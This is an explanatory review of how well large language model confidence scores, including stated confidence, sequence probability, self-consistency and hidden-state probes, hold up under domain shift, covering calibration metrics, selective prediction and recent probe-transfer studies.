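# How reliable are the confidence scores of large language models under domain shift and with more test-time compute?

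## What a confidence score is and how its reliability is measured

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that a large language model's answer is correct. A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People need such a score because these models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Domain shift and test-time compute both affect how far people can trust the score. Domain shift is a difference in topic, task, language or style between the data on which developers fitted or checked the score and the data on which they use it. Test-time compute is the computation a system uses to answer a question, for instance on longer reasoning or repeated attempts.

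Confidence scores are typically used as a gate that decides which answers need human review. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) describes a system that acts on every answer whose score reaches a threshold and sends the rest to a person. Without the gate, an operator can either act on every answer, including the wrong ones, or have people review them all, which limits the system to the reviewers' pace. The right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be. A wrong entry in a patient record is hard to reverse, while a mislabelled support ticket is easy to fix. Suppose the operator wants 95% of the automated answers to be correct. She grades a sample of answers and uses the lowest threshold that meets the target on that sample. She then relies on each score continuing to correspond to the same chance of being correct as it did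 when she graded the sample.

### Four families of score

Stated confidence, which papers usually call verbalized confidence, is the probability that a model, when prompted, writes down for its answer being correct, either next to the answer or in a second call. This method needs only text input and output, so it works with commercial models whose interfaces hide everything else. It uses only the few tokens that make up the number, or many more if the model reasons first. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied a closely related score called P(True). The model judges whether its own proposed answer, shown in the prompt, is true or false, and the score is the probability it gives to "True". Computing P(True) therefore requires access to token probabilities.

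Sequence probability uses numbers that the model produces anyway. Each token comes out of a probability distribution that depends on the prompt $x$ and on the tokens before it, and the score averages over the $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ of the answer. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, use the usual form:

$$C_{\text{seq}} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)\right)$$

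One confidence score is the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in its answer. A plain product would penalize long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.95, the product is 0.90 for two tokens and 0.36 for twenty. The score takes almost no extra computation once the answer exists, but not every commercial interface returns token probabilities. It also measures how likely a particular wording is, which is not quite the same as how likely the answer is to be right. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which are the same answer but split its probability between two wordings. They avoided this problem in their multiple-choice tests by giving each option a letter.

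For self-consistency the system answers the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the samples agree. With $K$ samples and a final answer $\hat{y}$,

$$C_{\text{sc}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_k = \hat{y}]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if sample $k$ gives that answer and 0 if not. Seven matching samples out of ten make a score of 0.7. Text access is enough here too, but the price is high: Zheng and colleagues, who drew five samples on top of the ordinary answer, put it at six times the normal decoding cost. Five samples also allow only six possible scores, which leaves few places to put a threshold. And something has to decide when two answers count as the same, which is easy for a number and hard for a paragraph.

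A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes on the way to each token. In the linear form the score is

$$s = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

with $\mathbf{h}$ the (standardised) hidden state. Developers fit the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ on answers that they have already graded as right or wrong, and leave the language model itself alone. Alves and Vermeersch fitted one with only 2,305 parameters. In use a probe costs less than generating a single token, according to Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. It does require open access to the model's internals and a stock of graded answers, and those answers have to come from some domain or other. The other three families can do without graded answers, though an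 operator still needs some in order to choose a threshold.

### Calibration, discrimination and coverage

A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of correct answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

$$P(\text{correct} \mid s = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

so that of 100 answers with a score of 0.8, about 80 are right. No finite sample can confirm this for every value of $p$. In practice researchers sort the $n$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by score and compare the accuracy of each bin, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, with its average score, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

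$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against score for each bin. It shows whether scores are too high (overconfidence) or too low (underconfidence), which ECE does not show because its formula takes the absolute value. Papers choose their bins differently. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, and Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. Zheng and colleagues use fifteen bins of equal width and warn that ECE can be unstable on their test sets of about 300 sentences. Small differences in ECE between two papers therefore mean little.

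The Brier score needs no bins. Write $c_i = 1$ if answer $i$ is correct and $c_i = 0$ if it is wrong; then

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - c_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a confidence of 0.5 on every answer yields 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the true probability of being correct gives the best expected score. ECE is not a proper scoring rule. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a forecaster can get a perfect ECE by giving the overall frequency of correct answers as its confidence on every question.

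Calibration concerns the values of a score; discrimination concerns only their order. Its usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^{+} = s^{-})$$

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged but ruin the calibration of scores that were previously well calibrated.

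The operator of a gate wants to know something more concrete, namely how much of the work the system can take over at an acceptable error rate. Selective prediction is the name for this arrangement, in which a system answers when its score reaches a threshold $\gamma$ and otherwise abstains. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, evaluate it with two quantities:

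$$\text{coverage}(\gamma) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \gamma], \qquad \text{risk}(\gamma) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \gamma]\,(1-c_i)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \gamma]}$$

Coverage is the share of answers that pass the confidence threshold, and risk is the share of errors among them. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk. Papers report either the area under the curve of risk against coverage or the largest coverage that still meets a fixed accuracy target, such as 95%. Coverage at a fixed target can be low even when the AUROC is fairly high. Alves and Vermeersch explain that the AUROC averages the ranking over all thresholds, while a strict target depends only on the answers with the highest confidence. A few mistakes among those answers can push the threshold up until hardly any answers pass.

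### Murphy's decomposition and the limits of rescaling

The Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination, and a formula that Murphy published in a meteorological journal in 1973 separates them. Take a group of answers that all have the score $s$, of which a share $a$ is correct. Their average squared error is

$$a(1-s)^2 + (1-a)s^2 = (s-a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

The term $(s-a)^2$ is the squared calibration gap of the group. The term $a(1-a)$ is what remains even if the score is exactly right, because a group that is 70% correct still contains right and wrong answers under one number. Averaging over all groups, with $\bar{y}$ for the overall accuracy, gives

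$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\bar{y}\bigr)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

(Small extra terms remain when bins contain a range of scores.) Despite its name, reliability is an error, calculated from the same gaps as ECE but with each gap squared, so a low value is good. Resolution is high when the score sorts answers into groups with very different accuracies. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and peaks at 0.25, when half the answers are right.

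A deliberately useless score, 0.81 for every answer, illustrates the terms. In Alves and Vermeersch's experiment, the language model answered 81% of questions correctly on the kind of data used for fitting and 65% on six other datasets. With those accuracies, the constant score has the following results.

| | Accuracy 81% | Accuracy 65% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.16 |
| Reliability (error) | 0 | 0.0256 |
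| Resolution | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1539 | 0.2275 |
| Brier score | 0.1539 | 0.2531 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ECE is zero on familiar data, but the score cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, because a threshold of 0.81 or less accepts every answer and any higher threshold rejects them all. The same score is miscalibrated on the new data. About three quarters of the rise in the Brier score comes from the uncertainty term, which the confidence score does not affect. Comparing raw Brier scores between an easy domain and a hard one is therefore a poor way to judge the quality of the confidence scores.

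Miscalibration has a cheap remedy. Where a model chooses among several options, it computes a raw number $z_j$ (a logit) for each of them and turns these into probabilities. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced under that name, divides the logits by one constant $T$ before that step:

$$\hat{p} = \max_j \frac{\exp(z_j/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)}$$

A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, a $T$ below 1 more extreme. Developers choose the value that minimises the negative log-likelihood, $-\sum_i \log \hat{p}(y_i)$, over a sample of questions with known answers $y_i$. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes this as a convex problem, so the fit has no false minima to get stuck in. The method is a simplified form of Platt scaling, which for a score on right-or-wrong outcomes computes

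$$s' = \sigma\bigl(a \cdot \text{logit}(s) + b\bigr), \qquad \text{logit}(s) = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

with two fitted constants. Two options and temperature scaling amount to $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$.

As long as $a$ is positive, this function only ever rises. An answer that outscored another before the correction outscores it afterwards, so the AUROC stays the same, and so does the largest coverage at any accuracy target. The correction moves the score of each group towards its accuracy and thereby shrinks the reliability term. It cannot split a group that lumps right and wrong answers together, which is what an increase in resolution would take. The constant score shows how little this can amount to: replacing 0.81 with 0.65 on the new data brings the ECE back to zero, and the gate is as useless as before. (Temperature scaling with more than two options can reorder some answers to different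 questions, since the result depends on all the logits, but that is a side effect and not a way to improve the ranking.)

Guo and colleagues assumed that the fitting data and the test data come from the same distribution. Domain shift means that the two datasets come from different distributions.

### What changes when the domain changes

Domain shift means that the inputs change, for example from company filings to tweets or from trivia to law. This alone need not harm a gate that automates answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to reviewers. If the new questions are harder and the scores drop exactly as much as accuracy does, a score of 0.9 still means 90% accuracy. The automated answers are then as accurate as the threshold implies, and the operator notices only that reviewers get more work.

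The share of correct answers may also change, which limits how much of the workload any gate can accept. With a score that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, a system could accept all the correct answers and then add wrong ones until accuracy fell to the 95% target. At an overall accuracy of 81%, it could accept 0.81/0.95, or 85%, of the workload. At 65%, it could accept only 68%. When accuracy falls in a new domain, part of the lost coverage is therefore due to the language model's additional errors rather than to the score.

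Calibration describes how the probability that an answer is correct depends on its score. This relation can change merely because accuracy changes. Suppose correct answers have the same distribution of scores in the new domain as in the old one, and so do wrong answers. The AUROC then stays the same, but by Bayes' rule a fall in accuracy shrinks the odds of being correct by the same factor at every score. If accuracy falls from 81% to 65%, the factor is (0.65/0.35)/(0.81/0.19), or about 0.44, and a score that used to mean a 90% chance of being correct now means 80%. Adjusting the constant $b$ in Platt scaling would fully correct this, but finding the right value requires the accuracy in the new domain, or a good estimate of it, and the operator usually has no graded answers from that domain. The relation can also change because whatever the score depended on in the old domain no longer goes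 together with being correct. The score then ranks answers less well, and rescaling cannot fix that.

Kamath and colleagues measured such a change in a question-answering model trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They used the probability of the model's top answer as the confidence score. Answers with a score of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on other datasets. They found that this difference mattered most when the system served familiar and unfamiliar questions together. On questions from a single source, the plain probability worked nearly as well as a trained correction, because the error affected all the scores in much the same way. In a mixture, an answer to an unfamiliar question with a score of 0.6 gets the same rank as an answer to a familiar question that is far more likely to be right. A calibration error that differs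 between domains therefore causes ranking errors, which a single temperature for all questions is poorly suited to fixing.

### Three ways to spend more computation

Test-time compute covers different procedures. One is longer reasoning, in which the model writes intermediate steps before its final answer, within a thinking budget (the number of reasoning tokens it may or must produce). The extra steps can change the answer and therefore the accuracy. They can also change the model's stated confidence, because the model generates it from text that includes those steps. Accuracy and confidence may both rise, but not necessarily by the same amount.

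Repeated sampling adds more attempts without improving the individual attempts. If a model solves a question in a share $\mu$ of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct is $1-(1-\mu)^k$, which for $\mu = 0.3$ and $k = 16$ is 99.7%. This helps when the answers can be checked, for example by running tests on a computer program. It does not help a majority vote if the other 70% of the samples agree on the same wrong answer, because self-consistency then gives that answer a score of about 0.7.

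When a model's answers are sampled, a confidence score can estimate two different probabilities. Yang and colleagues distinguish the chance that one particular response is correct from the model's expected accuracy $\mu$ on the question over many samples. If a model gets a question right seven times in ten, the ideal score for expected accuracy is 0.7. Measured against individual responses, each of them either right or wrong, that score has an average squared error of 0.21. This error is the variance $\mu(1-\mu)$, which remains even when the estimate of $\mu$ is perfect. Expected accuracy can help decide how many samples to draw for a question, but a gate acts on one particular answer and should use the probability that this answer is correct.

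Developers may let a system update itself during use by adjusting the model's weights, or only the constant that rescales its scores, on unlabelled questions from the new domain. Unlike reasoning and sampling, which affect only the current answer, an update makes later confidence scores depend on earlier questions. A threshold chosen before the update may therefore no longer fit.

### Findings from 2019 to 2022

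Research on confidence outside the training domain began before current language models existed. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared methods for estimating uncertainty on images, text and advertising data, and applied 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths each to two image collections. With every method, both accuracy and the quality of the confidence scores fell as the shift grew. Temperature scaling on undistorted data worked well for undistorted and slightly distorted images, but its ECE rose steeply under heavier distortion, and on the advertising data it gave a worse Brier score than no correction at all. Averaging several separately trained networks worked best under shift. In 2020, Kamath and colleagues studied selective question answering with BERT, an early language model, on test sets that were half SQuAD and half another dataset. Using the model's own probability to decide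 which questions to answer gave 48% coverage at 80% accuracy. A small classifier trained on SQuAD and a third dataset, which was not in the test set, raised coverage to 56%, while a perfect ranking would have reached 75%. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested language models with up to 52 billion parameters and found their probabilities well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, especially in larger models, though replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. P(True) improved when the model saw several of its own sampled answers before judging one of them, an early example of using extra computation to improve the confidence score rather than the answer. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. After training on trivia alone, these predictions still helped to separate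 solvable from unsolvable questions in arithmetic, code and story completion, but they were poorly calibrated there. None of these models reasoned at length before answering, and most were far smaller than those in use today, so experiments from 2025 and 2026 test whether the findings still hold.

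## Scores read from a model's hidden states, tested on new datasets

A probe learns to recognise correct answers from one set of graded answers, and the pattern it learns may not hold for others. Alves and Vermeersch measured how much of the work a gate can still take over when the questions change. They used gemma-2-2b-it, an open Google language model with about 2 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. For most questions, the model received a passage along with the question and wrote a short answer followed by a one-sentence explanation. The probe read the last layer's hidden state at the final token of that output.

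### A gate fitted on Wikipedia questions

Alves and Vermeersch fitted the probe on 74,873 graded answers and tested it on 10,705 others. SQuAD supplied 98.5% of the test answers, so "in domain" effectively means SQuAD here. The remaining 164 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose wrong options are common misconceptions, and are too few to rank the scores on such questions. A program graded the answers, counting a SQuAD answer as correct if it contained the reference answer or shared most of its words with it.

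The probe was compared with several other methods. Three were classifiers that used only the text of the passage, question and answer, so they can also be used with commercial models whose internals are hidden. Another was Laya, a separate small model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question without writing any text. The remaining methods were sequence probability, stated confidence, and a second call in which gemma judged its own answer. The table gives results on familiar data and on six datasets not used for fitting. It includes only the text classifier with the highest coverage on familiar data.

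| Score | AUROC, familiar data | AUROC, mean of six new datasets | Coverage at 95% accuracy, familiar data | Coverage at 95% accuracy, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.88 | 0.82 | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Text classifier (random forest) | 0.80 | 0.73 | 22.7% | 0.3% |
| Sequence probability | 0.80 | 0.73 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemma as judge | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
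| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On familiar data, the probe could replace human review for 62.1% of the answers, and 95% of those answers would be correct. Of the answers left for reviewers, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. When the threshold was chosen on nine tenths of the test answers and applied to the remaining tenth, the share that could skip review was almost the same, at 61.9%, so the figure does not come from tuning the threshold to one sample.

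Ranking by ECE would have put stated confidence (0.07) ahead of the probe (0.22) instead. But the model stated only eight different confidence values across all 10,705 answers, most of them close to its overall accuracy, and 91% of the wrong answers passed a threshold of 0.5. The probe's scores were too low, partly because the fitting procedure gave correct answers less weight. Platt scaling reduced the probe's ECE to 0.006.

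The six new datasets cover biomedical abstracts, film plots, school textbooks, English reading exams, paragraphs that require counting or comparing, and single sentences that state a fact. Alves and Vermeersch applied the probe unchanged. Gemma's accuracy fell from 81% to 65%, with 50% on the hardest two datasets and 82% on the easiest. The probe still ranked answers better than every competing method on all six, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.90. Its AUROC lead over sequence probability was 0.09, about the same as on in-domain data.

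The 0.5 threshold did worse. Precision (the accuracy of the accepted answers) fell from 0.95 to 0.88, so the error rate among them rose from 5% to 12%. Alves and Vermeersch then chose a new threshold using the correct grades of the new answers, which an operator would not have. Even then, coverage at 95% accuracy was 20.7%, a third of the earlier figure. No other score had coverage above 0.4%.

All of these results come from one small model. Both researchers work for Egen AI, the consulting company that funded the study, and they have not released their code.

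### Why the threshold fails while the ranking mostly holds

Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, TPR the share of correct answers that the gate accepts and FPR the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{a\cdot\text{TPR}}{a\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-a)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

On familiar data, at a threshold of 0.5, the probe accepted 76.1% of the correct answers and 17.9% of the wrong ones. With $a = 0.81$, the formula gives a precision of 0.95, which matches the observed value. If $a$ drops to 0.65 and the two acceptance rates stay the same, precision falls to 0.89. The measured precision was 0.88, so the drop in the language model's accuracy is enough to explain almost all of the loss.

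This calculation uses published figures and does not prove what happened. Alves and Vermeersch say that their data do not separate the effect of lower accuracy from that of shifted scores, and the scores did shift. The gate accepted 63% of the correct answers in the new datasets, down from 76%. For precision to be 0.88, it must have accepted about 16% of the wrong ones. Both rates fell, but their ratio hardly changed, so precision was close to the calculated value. The volume of automated work fell more than precision did. At the fixed threshold, the gate accepted about 47% of all answers, down from 65%, whereas lower accuracy alone would have reduced the share to 56%.

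The same formula in terms of odds shows what a strict accuracy target demands of a score:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

At 95% precision, the gate accepts 19 correct answers for every wrong one. When the model's accuracy is 81%, reaching that precision requires accepting correct answers at 4.5 times the rate of wrong ones. When accuracy is 65%, the rate must be 10.2 times as high. Only a much higher threshold can achieve this, and it rejects many correct answers.

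The published coverage figures allow a rough estimate of how much coverage was lost to lower accuracy alone. On familiar data, a threshold for 97% precision accepted 38.2% of the answers, which works out at about 46% of the correct ones and 6% of the wrong ones. At those rates, if a model is right 65% of the time, the threshold would accept 32% of its answers at a precision of just over 93%. Reaching 95% would take a stricter threshold, so coverage would fall below 32% even if the probe separated correct from wrong answers as well as before. Lower accuracy could thus account for about 30 or more of the 41 percentage points of coverage lost. This estimate assumes that correct and wrong answers would each have kept the same scores on the new datasets, but harder questions may well change the scores as well as the accuracy.

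The average also hides different kinds of failure. On the textbook questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.82, but most of its scores fell below the old threshold. The gate accepted only 21% of the correct answers and, by the same calculation, about 15% of all answers. A lower threshold would have let more correct answers through. On the paragraphs that call for counting or comparing, a quarter of the accepted answers were wrong. Lowering the threshold would make that worse, and raising it would reduce the number of answers accepted. If the acceptance rates from familiar data had held, precision would have been 0.81 for a model that is right half the time. The measured precision was 0.75, so the probe had also become worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. An operator cannot tell these two failures apart from the scores alone.

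### Larger shifts

On all six new datasets, gemma had to find a short answer in a passage, using the same prompt as for SQuAD. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, went further and varied in steps how much the test data differed from the data used to fit the probes. They trained more than 2,000 probes, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, two open models from 2024 with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Each probe had 1,800 training examples. They tested the probes on three datasets with answers of about two words (science questions, trivia and questions in a conversation) and three with long answers (biomedical questions and two collections of news articles to summarise).

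They report the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) instead of the AUROC. The procedure rejects answers one by one, the least confident first, and tracks the average quality of the rest. The area under that curve, compared with random rejection and with a perfect ranking, gives

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{score}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

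A perfect ranking has a PRR of 1, and a random ranking has an expected PRR of 0. Unlike the AUROC, the PRR can use grades between 0 and 1, which suits summaries that are partly right. A random ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.5, so a PRR of 0.6 and an AUROC of 0.6 are very different results.

The table shows Llama's results. The probes are small neural networks that read hidden states averaged over the tokens of the answer.

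| Training data of the probe | Middle layer, short answers | Last layer, short answers | Middle layer, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets, mixed tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

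Sequence probability had a PRR of 0.57 on the short answers. It needs no training, so a mismatch between training and test data cannot affect it. The middle-layer probe scored higher only in the domain it was trained on. Of the trained methods that Stacey and colleagues compared on short answers, only one beat sequence probability outside its training domain on Llama, and none did on Gemma. The one that did scored 0.59 after training on the nine other datasets, and it uses sequence probability as one of its components. On long answers, sequence probability was no better than chance either.

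The results do not follow the order of the rows. On short answers, training on one dataset from the same task did worse than training on several datasets from another task. For question answering, the single dataset contained medical questions, and the other datasets were all summaries. Variety in the training data may matter more than a shared task. Stacey and colleagues caution that their steps change several things at once, since a new task usually also brings a new topic, difficulty and answer length.

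The choice of layer and the choice of which tokens to read made little difference in domain but a large one after training on a different task. Averaged over both models and three test sets, middle-layer probes had a PRR of 0.58 in domain and last-layer probes 0.52. After training on a different task, the figures were 0.25 and −0.05. Averaging the hidden states over the whole answer and reading only its last token gave nearly equal results in domain (0.58 and 0.57), but 0.25 and 0.09 after training on a different task. A developer who tests a probe only on in-domain data would therefore have little reason to prefer one design to the other. Alves and Vermeersch's probe used the last layer and the last token, the less robust option in each case.

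Most of the results in the table come from a single training run, and runs vary, so the negative values do not show that a probe systematically scores wrong answers higher than correct ones. The last-layer probe trained on a different task and tested on science questions scored −0.33 in one run but averaged −0.02 over five, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The middle-layer results vary less between runs. Training on four times as many examples raised the middle-layer probe's PRR on a different task only from 0.30 to 0.32.

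The hidden states still contain information about correctness after a shift. Stacey and colleagues found that simple linear probes did well on each dataset when trained on that same dataset. But the pattern that separates right from wrong answers changes between datasets, so a probe fitted on one relies on the wrong pattern in another. They illustrated this with a regression that compresses the hidden states to two dimensions and predicts the quality of the answer. When the training data came from a different task, the rank correlation between predicted and actual quality fell from 0.54 to 0.27 on trivia and from 0.35 to −0.09 on biomedical questions.

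The paper's remedy is to measure how far a question's hidden state lies from the training data and, as that distance grows, shift weight from the probe to sequence probability. On short answers from Llama, the method scored 0.66 when trained and tested on the same dataset, 0.61 after training on the nine other datasets, and 0.57 on the three larger shifts. Sequence probability alone also scores 0.57 on those larger shifts, so the method keeps the probe from lowering the score there but gains nothing from it. The method does not help on long answers, because sequence probability is uninformative for them. It also ranks each answer against the full set of test answers, so it could not score questions one at a time as they arrive.

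### Features that travel better

A raw hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and a probe can learn any patterns in them that happen to correlate with correctness in the training data. A shorter summary leaves less room for that. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 kinds of probe input on seven benchmarks in three formats (short answer, yes-or-no and multiple choice), using open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They fitted the same kind of linear probe to each input, so differences in the results come from the input.

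In domain, few probe inputs did better than raw hidden states or attention features, which record how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. Their advantage shrank considerably on new data. Probes held up better there with compressed inputs, such as the ten highest token probabilities or a measure of how widely the hidden states spread. Performance dropped more when the question format changed than when only the dataset did. Larger probes improved in-domain results for some of the weaker inputs but generally made transfer worse.

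The best input in one domain can therefore be a poor choice for another. Srey and colleagues found the same in a harder test, in which they applied probes trained on the seven benchmarks to long texts about 500 people, places, works and events. An automatic system split each text into single factual claims, and the probe scored each claim. On Qwen3-8B, probes with compressed inputs were among the best methods on average. On Gemma and Llama, methods without any training were often as good or better. An input that worked for one subject, such as cities, could perform close to chance on another. Srey and colleagues recommend such probes as a starting point for developers who don't yet have graded answers from the new domain.

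The prompt can also affect how well a probe works. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, Srey and colleagues had the model answer directly, after one sentence of explanation, or after longer reasoning. The explanations did not lower the model's accuracy, but the probes generally separated right from wrong answers worst after a single sentence, and longer reasoning only partly reversed this. They suspect that one-sentence explanations add stock phrases with little information about correctness. On a set of mathematics problems, reasoning made Gemma more accurate, and the probes improved too.

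### A detector that recognised the task

The most discouraging result comes from Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They studied detectors for hallucinations, meaning statements in a model's output that the supplied text does not support. Their main dataset, RAGTruth, contains responses from several language models in which human annotators marked such statements. The models' tasks were answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from a structured data file.

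Annotators found hallucinations in 86% of the business descriptions written by LLaMA-2 7B, a model from 2023, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues built a deliberately naive classifier that flags every business description and nothing else, and it reached an AUROC of 0.71 on the full dataset. ReDeEP, then the leading method, reached 0.73 to 0.75, and a published probe on hidden states reached 0.70. One version of ReDeEP scored 0.73 overall, but within single tasks it scored 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on business descriptions. Most of its apparent skill therefore came from telling the tasks apart. This is easy to do from hidden states, since a linear probe on the last layer identified the business descriptions without error.

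When the detectors were tested on SQuAD, the AUROC of a logistic regression on hidden states fell to 0.51, from about 0.80 on RAGTruth as a whole. The published probe scored 0.55 and ReDeEP scored 0.52. Training on only the question-answering part of RAGTruth did not help, although SQuAD also asks for answers from a short passage; the logistic regression again scored 0.51.

A probe's AUROC can be near 0.5 after transfer because its signal was already weak, rather than because a good signal failed to transfer. Dubanowska and colleagues selected the layer for their transfer tests by its result on the full RAGTruth dataset, where recognising the task raises the score. In their tests between RAGTruth tasks, the logistic regression scored only 0.56 to 0.60 even on the task it was trained on, and 0.45 to 0.56 on the others. The experiment is strong evidence that a detector can have a good overall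 AUROC while barely distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, but it is weaker evidence about what happens to a probe that works well within each task.

Alves and Vermeersch's result does not have this flaw. Their familiar data consist almost entirely of one dataset, so recognising the dataset could not have produced an AUROC of 0.88. On the new data, they report a separate AUROC for each dataset, so differences in difficulty between datasets do not inflate the unweighted average of 0.82.

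### How grading changes the result

Researchers who need thousands of graded answers to fit a probe usually grade them automatically. Some methods check whether an answer exactly matches a reference answer or count the words the two share. AlignScore, a small trained model, estimates whether the answer is factually consistent with a reference text. A large language model can also act as judge. These methods mostly agree on two-word answers, but they can disagree so much on long ones that whether a probe appears to transfer to new datasets depends on the method used.

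Stacey and colleagues trained the middle-layer probe on Llama's answers to biomedical questions, once with grades from AlignScore and once with grades from GPT-5. They then tested each version against both graders. The table gives the PRR.

| Grader for training | Grader for testing | Trained on same dataset | Trained on nine others | Trained on different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
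| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

When GPT-5 grades the answers in both training and testing, the probe does well in its training domain and keeps a good part of its signal under domain shift. When AlignScore grades both, the probe keeps much less. The first figure in the third row shows that changing the grader can hurt the probe as much as changing the domain. The kind of question stayed the same between training and testing, but the result fell to about chance when the grader changed.

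For short answers the effect is smaller. The probe trained with AlignScore on a different task retained 56% of its in-domain PRR when AlignScore graded the test answers and 71% when GPT-5 did. Srey and colleagues also got their highest AUROC on short answers when an LLM judge did the grading. But a better grader did not make up for poor probe design. With GPT-5 grading, the last-layer probe still had a PRR of −0.24 after training on several datasets from a different task.

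GPT-5's grades can probably be treated as correct for short trivia answers, but there is little evidence that they can be for long answers. One member of Stacey's team compared 50 pairs of answers per dataset without seeing the automatic grades. On a scale from 0 (no agreement with the human preference) to 1 (full agreement), GPT-5 scored 0.52 on news summaries and AlignScore 0.32, but the uncertainty intervals overlap widely. A judge may also give higher grades to features of style that a probe can read easily from hidden states, which would raise the PRR without making the confidence score better at finding errors.

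Grading affects the results even for short answers taken straight from a passage. SQuAD's training questions have one reference answer each, while its test questions have several, and an answer that matches any of them counts as correct. When Alves and Vermeersch graded the test answers against a single reference, accuracy fell seven points, from 81% to 74%. By comparison, moving to six new datasets lowered it by sixteen points. The probe had been trained on single-reference grades, and grading the test the same way roughly halved its reliability error.

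### Why the studies disagree

Probes in these experiments kept anywhere from most of their ranking ability to none of it. The size of the shift explains part of this difference. Alves and Vermeersch changed the topic but kept the prompt, answer format and grading rules, and their probe retained 84% of its AUROC above chance (0.32 of 0.38). Stacey and colleagues' middle-layer probe retained 73% of its PRR on short answers under their mildest shift, and 41% to 56% under larger shifts. AUROC and PRR are different measures, so only the general direction of these results is comparable.

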